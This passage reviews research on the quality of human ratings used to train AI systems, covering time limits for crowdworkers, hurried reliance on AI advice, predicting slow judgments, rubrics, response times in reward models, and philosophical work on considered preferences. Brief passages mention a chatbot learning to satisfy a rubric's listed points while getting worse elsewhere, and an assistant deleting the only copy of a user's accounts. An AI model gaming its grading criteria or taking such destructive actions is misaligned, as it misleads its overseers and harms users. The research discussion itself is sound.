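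Haste is an unlikely explanation, however. When workers could take as long as they liked, half of them finished within about 13 seconds and three-quarters within 28. In the experiment with the best results, workers could not answer until the document had been on screen for the full period. When that period was 30 seconds, most workers had to spend longer on each document than they would have chosen. The rule hurried only the slowest workers, some of whom were probably doing something else at the same time.

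An ordinary time limit, which let people answer early, made little difference. Maddalena and colleagues measured agreement with experts' judgments using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Time allowed | American workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
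| Exactly 30 seconds to read | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Only the American workers improved clearly with the compulsory 30 seconds. The best reading time is also hard to pinpoint, because the scores rose and fell irregularly. For example, American workers scored 0.60 with 21.5 seconds, 0.54 with 25 and 0.61 with 30.

The same experiment tested whether many quick judgments are better than a few slower ones. The researchers divided 150 seconds of reading time per document among different numbers of people. With 25 people at six seconds each, the majority's agreement with the experts was 0.54 for Americans and 0.38 for Indians. With five people at 30 seconds each, it was 0.61 and 0.50. With three people at 50 seconds each, it was 0.48 and 0.49. In both countries, the group of 25 did worse than the group of five, but the group of three did no better than the group of five.

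Workers agreed with the experts least on technical topics, such as eye damage from ultraviolet light. A time limit that suits general topics may therefore be too short for rating chatbot answers about medicine or law, though the best limit in this experiment did not clearly depend on the topic.

When there was no time limit, both very fast and very slow judgments agreed less with the experts than those that took between 5 and 50 seconds. Rejecting only the fastest answers would therefore miss some poor ones. Speed can also come from efficiency. Maddalena, Roitero and Demartini (2020), in *Crowd worker strategies in relevance judgment tasks*, found that workers often used shortcuts to finish sooner. These included keyboard shortcuts, which may reduce the time a worker spends clicking without reducing how much they read.

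The experiments provide little evidence about fatigue, because each set contained only eight documents. American workers' first two judgments tended to be worse than their later ones, so practice mattered more than tiredness in sessions this short. To measure fatigue, a builder would have to randomly assign items to the beginning or end of a full shift and compare the ratings from each with experts' judgments.

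### When hurried people rely on AI

A company might try to save raters time by showing them an AI system's opinion first. This can spoil the ratings because hurried people are more likely to accept bad advice, and everyone who receives the same advice may make the same mistake.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. One group saw the recommendation before answering. A second saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A third got a random mix of these two arrangements and no help, and a fourth got no help.

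In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either without timers or with timers that suggested spending at most a minute on each puzzle. People who saw the recommendation first followed 41% of wrong or second-best recommendations without timers and 59% with them. For those who answered first, the share rose from 36% to 44%, though this increase is much less certain. The share did not rise in the group with the mixture.

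An earlier experiment with 159 people found no clear effect of time pressure. When people saw the advice first, they followed 51% of bad recommendations without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But each person alternated between working with and without timers, and people who had got used to working fast kept doing so after the timers disappeared. Removing a deadline may therefore not be enough to get considered judgments from experienced raters.

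When people are hurried, a majority vote can make the effect of bad advice larger. If five people see the same bad recommendation and each has a 41% chance of following it, the chance that at least three do so is 33%. If haste raises each person's chance to 59%, the chance that a majority follows it rises to 67%.

The advice still helped people choose good medicines. Without it, time pressure cut accuracy from 66% to 51%, with half credit for a second-best medicine. When people saw the recommendation first, accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%. This is useful when someone needs a quick decision, but the resulting labels are a poor way to find the AI system's errors because they partly repeat them.

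A builder can reduce this problem by recording each person's answer before showing the advice, so that the advice cannot influence that first answer. People under time pressure took 55 seconds per puzzle this way, compared with 41 when they saw the advice first.

### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

A builder can train a model to predict considered ratings from quick ones, rather than treating the two as equivalent. Evans and colleagues attempted this in 2018 in a joint project of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Ought, a research organization. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives cost as the motive, since a judgment that requires five hours of research yields a single label. The researchers hoped to collect many quick judgments and only a few slow ones, and have a model learn when the quick ones were good enough.

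The study used two tasks. In the first, people answered estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds to answer, then another 60 seconds and another 180 to revise their answer. In the second, people judged whether a politician's statement was true and could search the web. They had 30 seconds, then another 90, then another 360.

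More than 800 people gave more than 25,000 judgments, 18,577 of them on estimation questions. Most participants were volunteers. In a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the researchers had struggled to find a payment scheme that rewarded honest effort, because people could answer 50% to everything or secretly look up the answers.

Let h(q, u, t) be the probability that person u gives for question q at stage t, where t is 0 for the quick judgment, 1 for the middle one and 2 for the slow one. The model's prediction is ĥ. Its error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual slow judgments on a set of test cases T:

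error = (1/|T|) Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

The training data contained judgments from all three stages. The researchers also tested a version that hid most of the slow judgments, to imitate a project that could collect only a few. This version kept all three judgments in 3% of cases, the quick and middle ones in 7%, and only the quick one in 90%. If everyone had used the full time allowed, collecting this version of the estimation data would have taken about a tenth as long as collecting all of it.

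The table shows the errors, so lower is better. With all the slow judgments, the best model was a statistical one that pooled everyone's answers to each question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering.

| Method | Estimation, all slow judgments | Estimation, few slow judgments | Politics, all slow judgments | Politics, few slow judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
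| Best model | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Predict the correct answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average response, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

On estimation questions, the model kept 60% of its advantage over always predicting 50%, even after losing nearly all the slow judgments. It is unclear how much the quick judgments contributed to this, because the paper does not report how well a model would have done with the few remaining slow ones alone. The advantage was also modest to begin with. An error of 0.098 means that predictions were typically off by about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%.

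Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the idea, for several reasons. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People differed in accuracy, but most answered so few questions (the median was five) that the researchers could not distinguish skill from luck, at least among the best two-thirds. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a model to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. Finally, a single probability contains little information, especially since many questions were so easy that nearly everybody was confident and right.

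The small difference between quick and slow judgments does not mean that quick ones are good enough in general. On estimation questions, people had only up to four and a quarter minutes to reach their slow judgments. They were also revising their own earlier answers, so some may have stayed close to their first guess. The difference could be much larger for tasks where careful work takes hours. The researchers recommend tasks that need more thought and research, in which each additional bit of work slightly improves the answer. In a third task, researchers judged how useful machine learning papers were to them, but too few volunteers took part.

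Their work also suggests that quick judgments are most likely to fail on material that looks good but contains errors. A viewer notices within seconds that a video lecture is inaudible, but only careful checking reveals the errors in a clear and lively one. Quick ratings may therefore be good enough to remove terrible answers but not to choose between two that both look good. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), a slide presentation on the project, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues expect that training a system on quick judgments may at first improve its results by slow standards too, but that results by the two standards will eventually diverge. As chatbots produce fewer terrible answers, more comparisons are between answers that both look good, which quick ratings handle badly.

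### What language models change

In 2018, the researchers had difficulty training language models on so few questions. Today's models can reason about a question and often work out the answer, which removes one of the project's main obstacles. The last row of the table indicates how much this might help. A method given only whether each political statement was true, and how people respond on average to true and false ones, had an error of 0.112, better than the best model's 0.123. On estimation questions, the method's error was 0.111, slightly better than the best model's when that model had few slow judgments, but worse than the best model's when it had all of them.

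The task, however, is to predict people's judgments, so knowing the truth is not enough. If somebody thinks for four minutes about a true statement and gives it a 60% probability, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, while a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.01. This is why predicting the correct answer with certainty did worse than always predicting 50%. A language model would have to predict where people remain unsure or make mistakes even after careful thought. If the aim is instead to get the facts right, the builder can check the model against the facts directly and has less need for human judgments, whether quick or considered.

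The test would be fairly easy to repeat. Ought has shut down the website that collected the judgments, but the data and code are still public on GitHub as *Predicting Slow Judgments*. The code includes a program that generates new estimation questions. New questions matter because a current model may have seen the old political statements with the fact-checkers' verdicts, and could repeat the verdicts from memory.

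Language models can also do some of the slow work for human raters, such as finding the sources behind each claim in an answer. A rater could then check in one minute what would otherwise take ten. But the puzzle experiments suggest that hurried raters may accept the model's conclusion without looking at its evidence. It would be safer for the model to show the relevant passage and let the rater judge the claim.

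### Criteria and written reasons

An expert can also do the slow thinking in advance by writing a rubric, a set of criteria for grading answers to a question. Other people or an AI system then use the rubric to grade many answers. For a question about combining two medicines, a doctor might write a rubric that gives five points for naming a dangerous interaction, gives three for advising the patient to call a pharmacist, and deducts four for recommending a dose without asking about kidney disease.

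Such criteria can turn a hard judgment into several easy ones. A rater without medical training may not notice that an answer omits an interaction, just as the hurried workers did not notice that an image had no dog. With the criteria, the rater knows what to look for. The criteria can also save a lot of time. Suppose an expert needs ten minutes to rate an answer from scratch, but can spend an hour writing criteria that reduce grading to one minute per answer. The criteria save time from the seventh answer onward, and training may involve thousands of answers to the same question.

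Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, considers task and criteria design the most underestimated part of producing training data, because vague criteria lead to noisy labels even from capable people. Clear criteria also help raters resolve disagreements by showing them which point they disagree about. This is an opinion from a personal blog rather than a measured result, but it fits the evidence that people work quickly and accurately when they know what to look for.

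The main weakness of criteria is that every grader inherits the expert's mistakes. If the doctor forgets a third medicine that the patient is likely to take, all the graders will overlook it, and adding more graders will not help. A chatbot trained on the scores may also learn to satisfy the listed points while getting worse in ways the list does not cover. A builder can look for these gaps by asking a second expert to rate a sample of answers without the criteria and comparing the two sets of scores.

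Asking raters to explain their choices is a cheaper way to encourage care. In a test with more than 10,000 ratings of web pages on Mechanical Turk, requiring a reason made ratings more reliable, and experienced workers took almost no extra time. Reviewers can also check the reasons. If a rater writes that one answer "covers more detail" and the extra detail is false, the reviewer can correct the label. The rating alone would not have shown the mistake.

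## Can recorded response times improve what a reward model learns?

Response times have improved preference learning in simulations and in two small sets of real choices, about food and money. They did not help in a test on people's ratings of chatbot answers, and they can mislead a reward model if some raters are in a hurry.

Methods that use response times treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference and give it more influence on the reward model. This reverses the usual practice of distrusting fast answers and deleting them or giving them less weight. Giving a fast answer more influence is right if the rater was fast because the choice was easy, but wrong if the rater was running out of time.

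### What times add to choices

In the drift-diffusion model, how often a person picks the better option depends only on the product of the value difference v and the threshold b. Someone with v = 1 and b = 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, and so does someone with v = 2 and b = 0.5. Even unlimited data on their choices couldn't distinguish these two people, but response times could, because the first takes 0.76 units of time on average and the second takes 0.19.

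To separate b from v, count each choice as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. The average choice is then tanh(bv) and the average time is (b/v) · tanh(bv), so

average choice / average time = v/b

Choices alone reveal b × v, and this ratio reveals v/b. Multiplying the two gives v², and dividing b × v by v/b gives b². The calculation works only if all the answers come from people with the same v and b.

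Response times are most useful when nearly everybody makes the same choice. If b is 1, people pick the better option 99.75% of the time when v is 3 and 99.97% of the time when v is 4. A builder would need several thousand choices at each value of v to detect that difference. The average response time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25, which a builder can detect with a few dozen response times.

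### Methods that model the decision

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses the ratio in a system that chooses its own questions and has limited time to find a person's favorite option. In its example, customers of an online shop skip most products. The skips look alike, but a quick one suggests stronger dislike than a slow one. The method calculates the ratio for each question, then uses linear regression to estimate how much the person values each product feature. The ratio gives v/b rather than v, but this doesn't change the order of a person's preferences as long as their threshold stays the same.

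The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three real datasets and used the fitted models as simulated customers. The system settled on the wrong option less often when it used response times. But the simulated customers followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the simulations could not test whether real people do. The researchers also warn that response times may be unreliable when crowd workers' attention wanders.

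In most preference data, each pair of answers appears only once, so a builder cannot average the times for a pair. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) instead train a model to predict the average time for each pair. Any error in this prediction can distort the rewards. Suppose the true value difference is 1 and the true average time is 0.76, but the model predicts 0.61, 20% too low. The ratio then gives a value difference of 1.25, 25% too high.

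Sawarni and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a correction to the training loss. With b = 1, the loss for one comparison is

(y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

where y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the recorded time, t is the predicted average time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the value difference, and r is the final estimate. If r₀ is 10% too low in the example, r comes out only 2.5% too high, because the two errors multiply (10% of 25%).

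They tested the method only on simulated choices and response times, even when the images came from Pick-a-Pic, a real dataset of people's preferences. In one set of simulations, they measured how much value a user would lose by always taking the option with the higher predicted reward. Adding response times reduced this loss by 14% to 20% compared with using choices alone. Without the correction, adding them still reduced it by 13% to 17%, so most of the benefit came from the times themselves.

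Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone has the same preferences and the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues drop the assumption about preferences. Suppose 60% of people value answer A above answer B by 1, and 40% value B above A by 2. On average, they value B above A by 0.2, but with a threshold of 1, they choose A about 54% of the time. A reward model trained on choices alone would therefore rank A first. The response times show that the minority feels more strongly, since people who prefer B answer in 0.48 time units on average and the others in 0.76.

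Echenique and colleagues turn each answer into an estimate of the person's value difference, using the choice for its direction and the response time for its size. With a threshold of 1, an answer after 0.2 units of time gives an estimated size of 4, one after 0.4 units gives 1.5, and one after a full unit gives only 0.16. Each estimate is very noisy, but they prove that the average of the estimates approaches the population's average preference as the data grow, even if each person answers only once and nobody records who they are. The method estimates the shared threshold from the quickest answers, because very quick answers become rarer as the threshold rises.

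The test of the method used 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller amount of money on the same day and a larger amount after a delay of up to a year. Two numbers described each person's preferences, one for money and one for delay. Together they can be pictured as an arrow whose direction shows the balance between the two. From 5,000 anonymous choices, the method estimated the average direction to within about 4 degrees, while the standard method was off by 6 to 7 degrees. Both were close, so response times made only a modest difference here.

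Response times may help more when a model must adapt to new people from a few examples. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a small language model, GPT-2, on the choices of 42 people who picked between pairs of foods. Given 16 example choices from people outside the training group, it predicted their other choices with 63.1% accuracy. Adding response times raised this to 70.5%. With four examples, the gain was about two percentage points.

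These are real response times, but comparing foods requires little reading. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, using response times raised a simpler model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people from 78.3% to 89.1%, but lowered it on familiar kinds from 93.6% to 87.8%.

### Ranking answers by speed

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in score. It uses only this order and assumes no particular formula for response times, so an answer that took an hour because the annotator went to lunch has no more effect than any other slowest answer.

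For two comparisons by one annotator, let s₁ be the difference in score between the chosen and the rejected answer in the faster comparison, and s₂ the same difference in the slower one. Training tries to increase

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the result is 0.49. If s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 2, it is 0.22. The Bradley–Terry model gives 0.64 in both cases because it ignores the order. When a comparison has no others to rank it against, ResponseRank reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so a builder can mix data with and without response times.

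With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the standard method using 61% to 83% of the data. The simulations were small, with 50 comparisons split among five groups representing annotators of different speeds. When the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model, the standard method correctly predicted 76.3% of new choices and ResponseRank 77.7%. This gain depended on ranking each group's comparisons separately. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked all the comparisons together, accuracy fell to 69.9%, because naturally fast annotators' choices then ranked as strong preferences.

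They then tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers. Four annotators judged each pair, but to imitate ordinary preference data, the researchers trained the reward models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, averaged over 30 training runs.

| What determined the ranking | Score |
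|---|---|
| No ranking (standard method) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Whether the annotator called the preference clear or slight | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did about five points worse than the standard method. The times therefore contained almost no usable information about how strong the preferences were, and training the model to reproduce a meaningless order made it worse.

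Using agreement among annotators raised the score by 3.0 points and let the model match the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs. This doesn't necessarily make the data cheaper, since measuring agreement took four judgments per pair. When Kaufmann and colleagues instead put the extra judgments into the Bradley–Terry loss as probabilities, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

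Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times failed because they covered more than the choice itself. Annotators also rated how strong their preference was, judged the answers on several criteria and explained their decisions. Somebody with a strong preference might choose quickly but then write a long explanation.

Response times also reflected the length of the answers. Within a typical annotator's work, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement, the best available measure of preference strength. Even that weak correlation was partly due to length, because annotators agreed slightly less about longer texts, and comparing only texts of similar length weakened it to −0.05. A dataset in which annotators only choose could show whether the extra tasks obscured the link between time and preference strength, but long answers would still be a problem.

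### How haste passes for conviction

A person in a hurry decides on less evidence, so their threshold b is lower. If a method uses the same threshold for everyone, the resulting speed will lead to a larger estimate of v. The table shows what a builder would infer about four raters by assuming that each has a threshold of 1.

| Rater | True v | True b | Picks better option | Average time | v inferred from choices | v inferred from choices and times |
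|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, clear preference | 1.5 | 1 | 95% | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Calm, moderate preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| Rushed, moderate preference | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rushed, weak preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1 |

The rushed rater with a moderate preference chooses less consistently, so an estimate from choices alone makes the preference look half as strong as it is. An estimate from the ratio of choices to response times makes it look twice as strong as it is. Underestimating a rushed rater's preference is usually the safer error, because it reduces the influence of the noisier answers.

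Comparing times only within each annotator does not solve this if the same person is calm in the morning and rushed in the afternoon. ResponseRank would usually rank the weak preferences from the afternoon, which take 0.24 units on average, as stronger than the clear ones from the morning, which take 0.60. It would then train the reward model to give the largest score differences to the pairs that the annotator judged least reliably.

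The error can even reverse a population's average preference. Suppose half of the raters are calm (threshold b = 1) and value A above B by 1, while the other half are rushed (b = 0.5) and value B above A by 0.5. The true average favors A by 0.25, and 63% of the choices go to A. But Echenique and colleagues prove that if thresholds differ, their estimate of the threshold approaches the lowest one in the data, here 0.5. Almost all the calm answers are slow for a threshold of 0.5, so a calm rater's preference is estimated as about 0.12 instead of 1. The estimated average then favors B by 0.19.

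Sawarni and colleagues' correction does not prevent this. It protects against wrong predictions of the average time, but here the builder could know all the average times exactly and still misinterpret them.

A strict time limit on each comparison can lead to slow answers rather than fast ones. If a rater struggles until the last second and then guesses, methods that use response times correctly treat the slow answer as a sign of a weak preference. These methods misjudge preferences mainly when people hurry from the start, for example because they are paid per comparison or have fallen behind a target.

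Haste can also change what people prefer. If a rater reads only the opening of each answer, v in the model describes a preference between the openings. The rater may choose the more polished opening quickly and consistently, and correcting the threshold would not reveal the mistake. It also would not reveal a quick, confident error on a question of fact.

### Which timing records to keep

To tell whether a quick answer reflects haste or conviction, a builder has to know which answers people gave under similar conditions. The most important condition to record is the time allowed, including the formal limit and any target or visible timer. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as people who used the same interface or did the same type of task. A builder could likewise estimate one threshold for raters given one minute per comparison and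 another for raters given five.

A comparison's position in the session can help identify answers that a rater rushed at the end of a shift. Position is a weaker clue, because people also get faster with practice. It would be easier to interpret alongside a record of the rater's breaks and how far they were behind any target.

The length of both texts matters because reading can take much longer than choosing. Echenique and colleagues can correct for reading time if it is the same for everyone, but not if it varies and each person answers only once. For longer texts, they suggest adding length to the model as a feature that affects v. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that raters may skim long texts, so length does not reliably show how long they read. It would be better to record separately when the texts appeared, when the rater chose, and when the rater finished any other questions. *Enhancing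 Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* suggests tracking raters' eyes to detect lapses of attention, though this would be hard with a large remote workforce.

Finally, a builder needs to know each person's usual speed, which requires linking that person's answers. This gives up part of the anonymity that Echenique and colleagues' method allows, but a random code is enough to link the answers without a name.

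Dividing the data by all of these conditions leaves fewer answers to compare within each group. When Kaufmann and colleagues grouped MultiPref only by annotator, 2% of comparisons were alone in their group, and this rose to 42% when they also divided the texts into 32 length bands. Those comparisons fall back on the Bradley–Terry model, so their response times add no information.

The clearest test would be to have similar raters judge the same pairs under randomly assigned time limits. If one group answers faster than another but its raters agree less, its threshold is probably lower. If raters under the same limit answer one pair faster and more consistently than another, their preference on that pair is probably stronger. A few hundred such pairs could show whether response times are informative in a particular dataset before a builder uses them on the rest. Without that check, or at least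 records of the conditions raters worked under, it is safer to train on the choices alone.

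## Which judgment should an AI learn from?

An AI system meant to serve people should usually favor the judgments they would stand by after thinking. But reflection sometimes makes choices worse, and behavior alone can't show which choice a person really wants. (A model that only predicts people avoids the problem, because it should learn both kinds of judgment.)

The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics center at the University of Chicago, illustrates the case for considered judgments in a summary of Agan and colleagues' work. The institute infers that someone who takes a donut at a breakfast buffet without thinking, but would choose a banana on reflection, truly prefers the banana.

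### Rawls's rule for selecting judgments

The philosopher John Rawls wanted to find ethical principles that would reproduce people's moral judgments case by case, much as a developer fits a model to data. Some judgments are poor evidence, so his *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) uses only "considered" ones. The person judging must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar one, and the person must have looked carefully into the facts and heard all sides. The person must also feel certain, and competent judges must generally agree on similar cases. The person must not have reached the judgment by consciously applying an ethical principle.

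Rawls set no minimum time for making a judgment, but haste usually prevents a careful look at the facts. A quick judgment can still count as considered, because Rawls wanted judgments to be intuitive without being impulsive, and an intuitive judgment may follow a thorough inquiry. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls reduced the conditions to the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well, and set aside judgments people make when upset or frightened.

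Two of the 1951 conditions point to problems with training data that giving raters more time would not fix. A rater who may lose pay for disagreeing with the expected answer has reason to fear disagreeing, however long the rating takes. And if raters follow a company's written guidelines, their ratings cannot show whether the guidelines are right. Rawls similarly excluded judgments made by consciously applying principles, because a principle would always pass a test against judgments that people had derived from it.

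Requiring confidence is harder to defend. People tend to hesitate over close cases, so this rule would discard many slow judgments on hard questions and keep snap judgments that people feel sure about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of someone with far-right convictions who also feels an uncertain pull toward equality. Removing the uncertain judgments would leave only the convictions. Judgments can also meet all of Rawls's later conditions and still be badly wrong.

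Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue against filtering judgments in advance. Someone who thinks "I am being treated unfairly here" may be upset and have a personal stake, but may also know something that a calm observer does not. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would keep such a judgment and check it for distortion later, when comparing it with other judgments and general principles. They accept that filtering can save time when an inquiry has a deadline.

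Their proposal is closer to conditioning than to filtering, because it keeps the judgment in the data along with the reasons to doubt it. But it requires someone to examine each judgment. Nobody does that for a million ratings, so a builder who keeps them all needs another way to find the mistakes.

### Two selves, one record of clicks

A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may be hoping that the host won't refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to explain how an online platform can harm its users even if the people who run it only want to make them happy.

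They model a user as two selves who look at a series of posts or videos. If an item tempts the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items have no value to it, but the user leaves only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. If v is the average value of a wanted item, and W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time, then on average

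session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. The table shows four cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Most tempting that the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
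| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the last two cases, sessions are equally long, but one user gains nothing and the other gains 10. A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish them. If p rises above 0.83, the reflective self expects a visit to do more harm than good, and the user quits. As long as the benefit is positive, more temptation makes sessions longer, so a platform that changes only p gets the longest sessions by raising it until the user gains nothing.

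Items can also become more tempting and better at the same time. If p rises from 0 to 0.5 and the items improve, with v rising from 2 to 2.5, the benefit grows from 5 to 6.5. A rule that discounted every impulsive choice would miss this improvement.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, so their model is not evidence for that view. The users in their model are also not short of time. Somebody with a free evening may watch ten videos because each one starts before they have decided whether to continue. Filtering out only the choices people made under a deadline would leave these choices in the data.

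### Approval after five days of thought

Evans's slide presentation *Predicting Slow Judgment* describes an AI system that takes whichever action people would approve of most after slow judgment, such as five days of thought. The idea builds on Paul Christiano's proposal for "approval-directed" agents, which choose the action that a human overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. The system would learn to predict people's verdicts, so they would not have to spend five days on every action.

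The argument for learning from slow judgment is that it can take more into account. Suppose an assistant proposes to free up disk space by deleting old files. A person who rates the plan in ten seconds sees that it solves the problem. With more time, the person might discover that the files include the only copy of last year's accounts. Evans expects slow judgments to consider safety and long-term effects as well as progress on the task.

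For factual questions, a builder could train the system on the truth instead, but Evans is ultimately interested in judgments that depend on preferences, which have no objectively correct answer. The main obstacles to learning from slow judgments are cost and difficulty. A slow judgment may involve mathematics, experiments or moral deliberation, and a system that predicts it may have to do the same work. Evans also wants such a system to be about as fast and as cheap to train as one that learns from quick ratings or advertising revenue, because companies would otherwise have a strong reason to use those signals.

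More time does not always improve judgment, however. In the pilot for the slow-judgment dataset, people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. On political statements, their average squared error tended to rise with time, because squared error heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Participants had at most nine minutes, though, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of five days of research.

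### When reflection makes choices worse

The best-known evidence against reflection is a study of strawberry jam. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate several brands and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who first analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and those who analyzed their reasons also agreed less with expert opinion.

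Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste, because a student may like a jam that experts do not. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by using people's own later opinion as the standard, which is close to asking whether they stand by their judgment. They let people choose a poster to take home. According to the review *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, those who had deliberated were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later.

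The usual explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. Someone may like a painting without being able to say why, but can easily explain that a cartoon is funny. If they choose by the reasons they can state, they may end up with the cartoon and tire of it. The same review proposes that deliberation should hurt only when the first feeling is a good guide, as with a poster meant just to please its owner. The effect is therefore no reason to trust a first feeling about whether two medicines are safe to combine.

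These experiments tested the effect of analyzing reasons, not of having more time, so they apply most directly to companies that ask raters to explain their choices. Asking for explanations made ratings of web pages more reliable, but raters can agree because they all rely on the reasons that are easiest to write down. On matters of taste, it would be safer to record the choice before asking for an explanation.

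People's explanations of their choices are sometimes accurate. In *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes*, participants in five studies made choices and then reported how they had made them. Many of the reports were highly accurate when checked against computer models of the choices. This is consistent with the poster study, because people can describe a choice correctly afterward even if analyzing it beforehand would have changed it.

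Reflection also gives people time to work out what others would approve of, which may have influenced how users rated posts in the Facebook audits. And people value deliberation for its own sake. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* found that people rated deliberate reasoners above intuitive ones even when both had scored 95% on the same kind of test. So when people say they prefer their considered judgments, that is only weak evidence that those judgments are better.

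### Whose judgments would a discount remove?

People with two jobs or small children have less time to deliberate than others, so a rule that discounts hurried judgments will also give these people's views less weight. This can distort the data even if nobody would have answered differently with more time.

Suppose that 100 overworked people and 100 people with more free time each rate the same pair of chatbot answers. In the overworked group, 80 people hurry and 70% prefer the shorter answer. In the other group, 20 people hurry and 30% prefer it. Within each group, hurried and unhurried raters prefer the shorter answer at the same rate. Overall, 50% prefer it. If each hurried rating counts a quarter as much as an unhurried one, the overworked group's share of the total weight falls from 50% to 32%, and the estimated preference for the shorter answer falls to 43%. Removing the hurried ratings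 entirely lowers it to 38%.

A builder can avoid this by discounting hurried ratings only within each group and keeping each group's total weight unchanged. The few unhurried ratings from overworked people then count for more, which makes the estimate noisier. Paying these people for extra time would let them give more unhurried ratings.

Even a considered judgment can be the wrong guide if it assumes the person has plenty of time. A parent with ten minutes to cook tonight wants a ten-minute recipe. With a free afternoon, the same parent might choose a stew, but that is no reason for an assistant to suggest one tonight. A better guide is what the parent would choose after thinking carefully about an evening with ten minutes to cook.

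### Why behavior alone cannot settle the question

Collecting more data on people's behavior is not enough to avoid these disputes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a model cannot work out what people want from their behavior without further assumptions.

Suppose a chess player always protects the queen with five minutes left and always loses it with five seconds left. The table lists four explanations.

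| What the player wants | How well the player pursues it |
|---|---|
| To keep the queen | Well with five minutes left, badly with five seconds left |
| To keep the queen with five minutes left and lose it with five seconds left | Perfectly |
| Nothing | The player follows a fixed habit that has nothing to do with any goal |
| To lose the queen | Badly with five minutes left, well with five seconds left |

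All four predict exactly the same moves, so watching more games would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann write the general case as

π = p(R)

where π is everything the person would do in every situation, R is what the person wants, and p is the way that the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. For any behavior π and any set of wants R, some p makes the equation true. The proof takes one line, because p can be a rule that produces π whatever the person wants.

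Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The second and third explanations require little more than a description of the behavior itself, so no explanation can be much simpler. The fourth is the first with both parts reversed, so the two are about equally simple.

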